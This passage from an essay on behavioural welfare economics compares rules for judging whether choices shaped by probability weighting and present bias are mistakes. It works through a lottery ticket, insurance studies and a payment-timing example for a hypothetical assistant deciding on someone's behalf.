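Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Models of Risk Preferences*, reject treating probability weighting as a bias by default. In their approach, an observer estimates a person's risk preferences and beliefs with the best models the evidence supports, then works out what those estimates imply for a further choice. The person's actual choice counts as a welfare gain if it matches and a welfare loss if it doesn't. If the best model includes nonlinear probability weighting, that weighting is part of the standard used to judge the choice. They allow an exception when a policy-maker has an explicit, well-motivated reason to use expected utility theory instead.

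The approach draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which people explain behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to one another. Harrison and Ross, like Armstrong, don't expect to find preferences as objects in the brain. They treat the attributed preferences as the observer's prior beliefs, which are open to argument and revision.

Under this rule, some of a person's choices can still count as mistakes. If separate lottery choices imply γ = 0.61, the ticket is worth 13 dollars to the buyer, who gains 3 dollars by buying it. If those choices imply γ = 0.8, the ticket is worth only about 8.60 dollars, and buying it is a mistake that loses the buyer about 1.40 dollars. But an analyst using the rule can't detect an error that affects both tasks. If the buyer misperceives small probabilities everywhere, or guesses whenever a problem is tedious, the analyst will treat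 the error in the lottery task as a preference and use it to justify buying the ticket.

The rule also needs estimates that describe this person and still hold when the assistant acts. Two chapters in the volume edited by Harrison and Ross give reasons to be wary of assuming this. Wilcox shows how much probability weighting differs between individuals. If a third of people overweight the worst outcomes, a third overweight the best and a third overweight neither, a single curve fitted to all of them can have the familiar inverted-S shape even though nobody in the group has it. This matters particularly for hybrid models because their curves mainly describe populations. Morten Lau, Hong Il Yoo and Hongming Zhao followed the same people over time and found that none of the three sources of caution in prospect theory (utility, weighting and loss aversion) seemed stable, although expected utility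 estimates from the same data were stable.

### The verdicts on the ticket and the early payment

The table applies each rule to the buyer with γ = 0.61 and linear utility, and to the person with β = 0.8 and δ = 1. It uses the prices assumed above and, for experienced utility, the feelings assumed in the discussion of the ticket.

| Rule | Premise it adds | Ticket at 10 dollars | 100 dollars now or 120 in a month |
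|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, weighting removed | Only outcomes and true odds matter | Decline (worth 5) | No verdict |
| Expected utility, refitted | The closest consistent ranking is good enough | Decline (worth about 2) | No verdict |
| Unambiguous choice, all choices kept | Frames don't affect welfare | No verdict (worth 7 to 13) | No verdict |
| Unambiguous choice, suspect choices removed | The remaining choices are sound | Decline (worth 7) | Wait |
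| Long-run criterion | Advance plans show what is good for a person | No verdict | Wait |
| Reflective endorsement | Considered judgement outranks impulse | Depends on the buyer's answer | Depends on the person's answer |
| Choices of informed people | Expertise is unrelated to tastes | Decline (worth 6) | Depends on what they choose |
| Estimated preferences | Estimates from other choices carry over, bends included | Buy (worth 13) | Take the 100, if the rule extends to discounting |
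| Experienced utility | How life feels is what counts | Buy if hope counts (worth 11.10) | Wait, unless waiting is unpleasant enough |

The rules' verdicts differ much more on the ticket than on the early payment. Depending on the rule, the ticket is worth between about 2 and 13 dollars, and the assistant's decision changes too. For the early payment, only the rule that takes estimated preferences as the standard clearly favours the 100 dollars. The agreement on waiting is weaker evidence than it seems, because the long-run criterion and the trimmed domain both rest on distrust of choices made when money is immediately available, and someone who rejects that distrust would reject both.

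### How large are the differences in practice?

Insurance is the best-studied case because researchers can set the odds and the premium, then judge whether each purchase was worth it to the buyer. In *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, Harrison and Ng (2016) estimated people's risk preferences from their choices between lotteries. In a separate task, the same people decided 24 times whether to insure fully against a loss with stated odds. The gain from a policy is its value to that person, given their estimated preferences, minus the premium.

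Harrison and Ng found that people gave up a large amount of this surplus by insuring when they shouldn't or failing to insure when they should. The number of people who bought a policy was a misleading guide to whether the insurance benefited them, although many studies judge insurance schemes in poor countries by that number.

These gains depend on the standard used to value the choice. Suppose someone with linear utility and a probability-weighting parameter of γ = 0.61 faces a 10% chance of losing 100 dollars and can insure against it for 15. Under expected utility theory with the true odds, the policy is worth 10 dollars, so buying it loses 5. Under rank-dependent weighting, the 90% chance of no loss gets a weight of 0.71 and the loss gets 0.29. The policy is then worth 29 dollars, so buying it gains 14.

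In the experiment, Harrison and Ng initially classified each person as following expected utility theory unless their lottery choices showed statistically significant probability weighting. Brian Monroe tested this step with simulations and found that it could substantially change the estimated welfare effects, though more in size than in direction. Because noise might hide the weighting curve of someone the test assigns to expected utility theory, Harrison and Ross advise using the rank-dependent model for everyone by default. Monroe's result concerns how to classify people when estimates are uncertain, so it doesn't establish that the direction would hold for the ticket buyer. The insurance example shows that the sign of the welfare effect can easily change when a strong bend in the weighting curve is certain and the dispute is over whether to respect it.

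Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, show that using Bayesian methods, which combine each person's choices with prior expectations about people's preferences, also changes the evaluation of insurance purchases. The estimates can also guide decisions while people are still choosing. In one calculation for 111 participants, total welfare rises by 108% if the experimenter stops offering insurance halfway through to everyone who has lost from it so far. This gain is measured by the estimated preferences, and an analyst who used expected utility theory with the weighting removed might withdraw the insurance from different people.

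### Acting when the standards disagree

The most cautious response is to act only where all plausible standards agree. If they put the ticket's value between 2 and 13 dollars, the assistant buys at 1 dollar and declines at 14. Most tickets it meets will be priced in between, where doing nothing isn't neutral because one side of the dispute recommends not buying. With the two payments, doing nothing isn't possible, because the person will receive one of them.

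Naik and Reck show how a planner could weight the standards instead:

W(x) = ψ₁u₁(x) + ψ₂u₂(x) + …

Here u₁(x) is the value of option x under one standard, u₂(x) is its value under another, and the weights ψ add up to 1. A weight can represent either the probability that a standard is right or a moral judgement about how much that standard should count.

The bent curve has two serious readings. Buying the ticket gains 3 dollars if the bend is a preference and loses 5 if it is an error. With weight ψ on preference, the purchase is worth 3ψ − 5(1 − ψ) = 8ψ − 5, so the assistant should buy only if ψ is above 62.5%. Taking the early payment of 100 dollars gains 4 by today's valuation and loses 20 by the long-run criterion, so the assistant should wait unless today's valuation gets more than five-sixths of the weight. The assistant can therefore have a clear answer even when it is quite unsure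 whether β reflects preference or error.

Adding the standards together assumes that a dollar of value under one is comparable with a dollar under the other. Economists face the same problem when they compare one person's happiness with another's, and Naik and Reck don't claim to have solved it. They also assume that exactly one frame reveals what the person should choose, even if nobody can find out which. Anyone who agrees with Sugden that there may be no such frame will read the weights as a policy choice rather than as probabilities.

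A planner who can't defend any particular weights might prefer a worst-case rule, which picks the option whose lowest value across the plausible weights is highest. If any weight is plausible, the assistant should decline the ticket, because buying could lose 5 dollars and declining loses nothing. But if the buyer already has the ticket and can return it for a full refund, the assistant should keep it, because returning it could gain 5 dollars or lose 3 compared with keeping it. The rule's recommendation therefore depends on which situation the analyst assumes has equal welfare under the two standards. If that is always the present situation, the rule amounts to leaving things as they are.

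*Normative Economics and Paternalism* raises a different objection to weighing a person's selves as if they were citizens. It argues that an analysis containing only selves has no person whose autonomy could matter, and that only persons have values, though selves may have preferences. On this view, paternalism could fit liberal principles only if reasonable people can recognise their own failures and agree to a rule that may override their preferences.

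That favors explaining the choice and asking the person. *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures* (2018) contrasts nudging, which steers people by arranging how options appear, with "boosting", which improves their general skills and the ways they can represent a problem. An assistant could boost the ticket buyer by showing what 5 wins in 100 draws looks like, then ask whether to buy such tickets in future.

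Suppose the assistant can ask the buyer whether the bend in the curve is a preference or an error, considers the two equally likely, and would otherwise decline the ticket. If a truthful answer reveals a preference, the buyer gains 3 dollars, so asking is worth 1.50 dollars on average. That barely justifies interrupting the buyer for one ticket, but for a weekly ticket over a year, a single question is worth up to 78 dollars. The calculation assumes, as reflective endorsement does, that the answer can be trusted, but the way the assistant explains the odds may influence it.

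The assistant could also defer, either by copying what the person would have done or by leaving the decision to them. Copying treats γ and β as values, which has the problems already described. Leaving the decision to the person makes no claim about the components. It also fits Sugden's view, which judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people and not by an estimate of their welfare. But an assistant that returns every decision is little help to someone who delegated their shopping or savings to avoid making them.

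How much an assistant should do on its own authority also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess about the ticket loses the buyer a few dollars, and the buyer can give new instructions the following week. The patient facing an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death can't revise the decision afterwards. The corrected utility of 0.71 is a reason to explain the odds again and ask what the patient fears, but a poor reason to schedule the operation.
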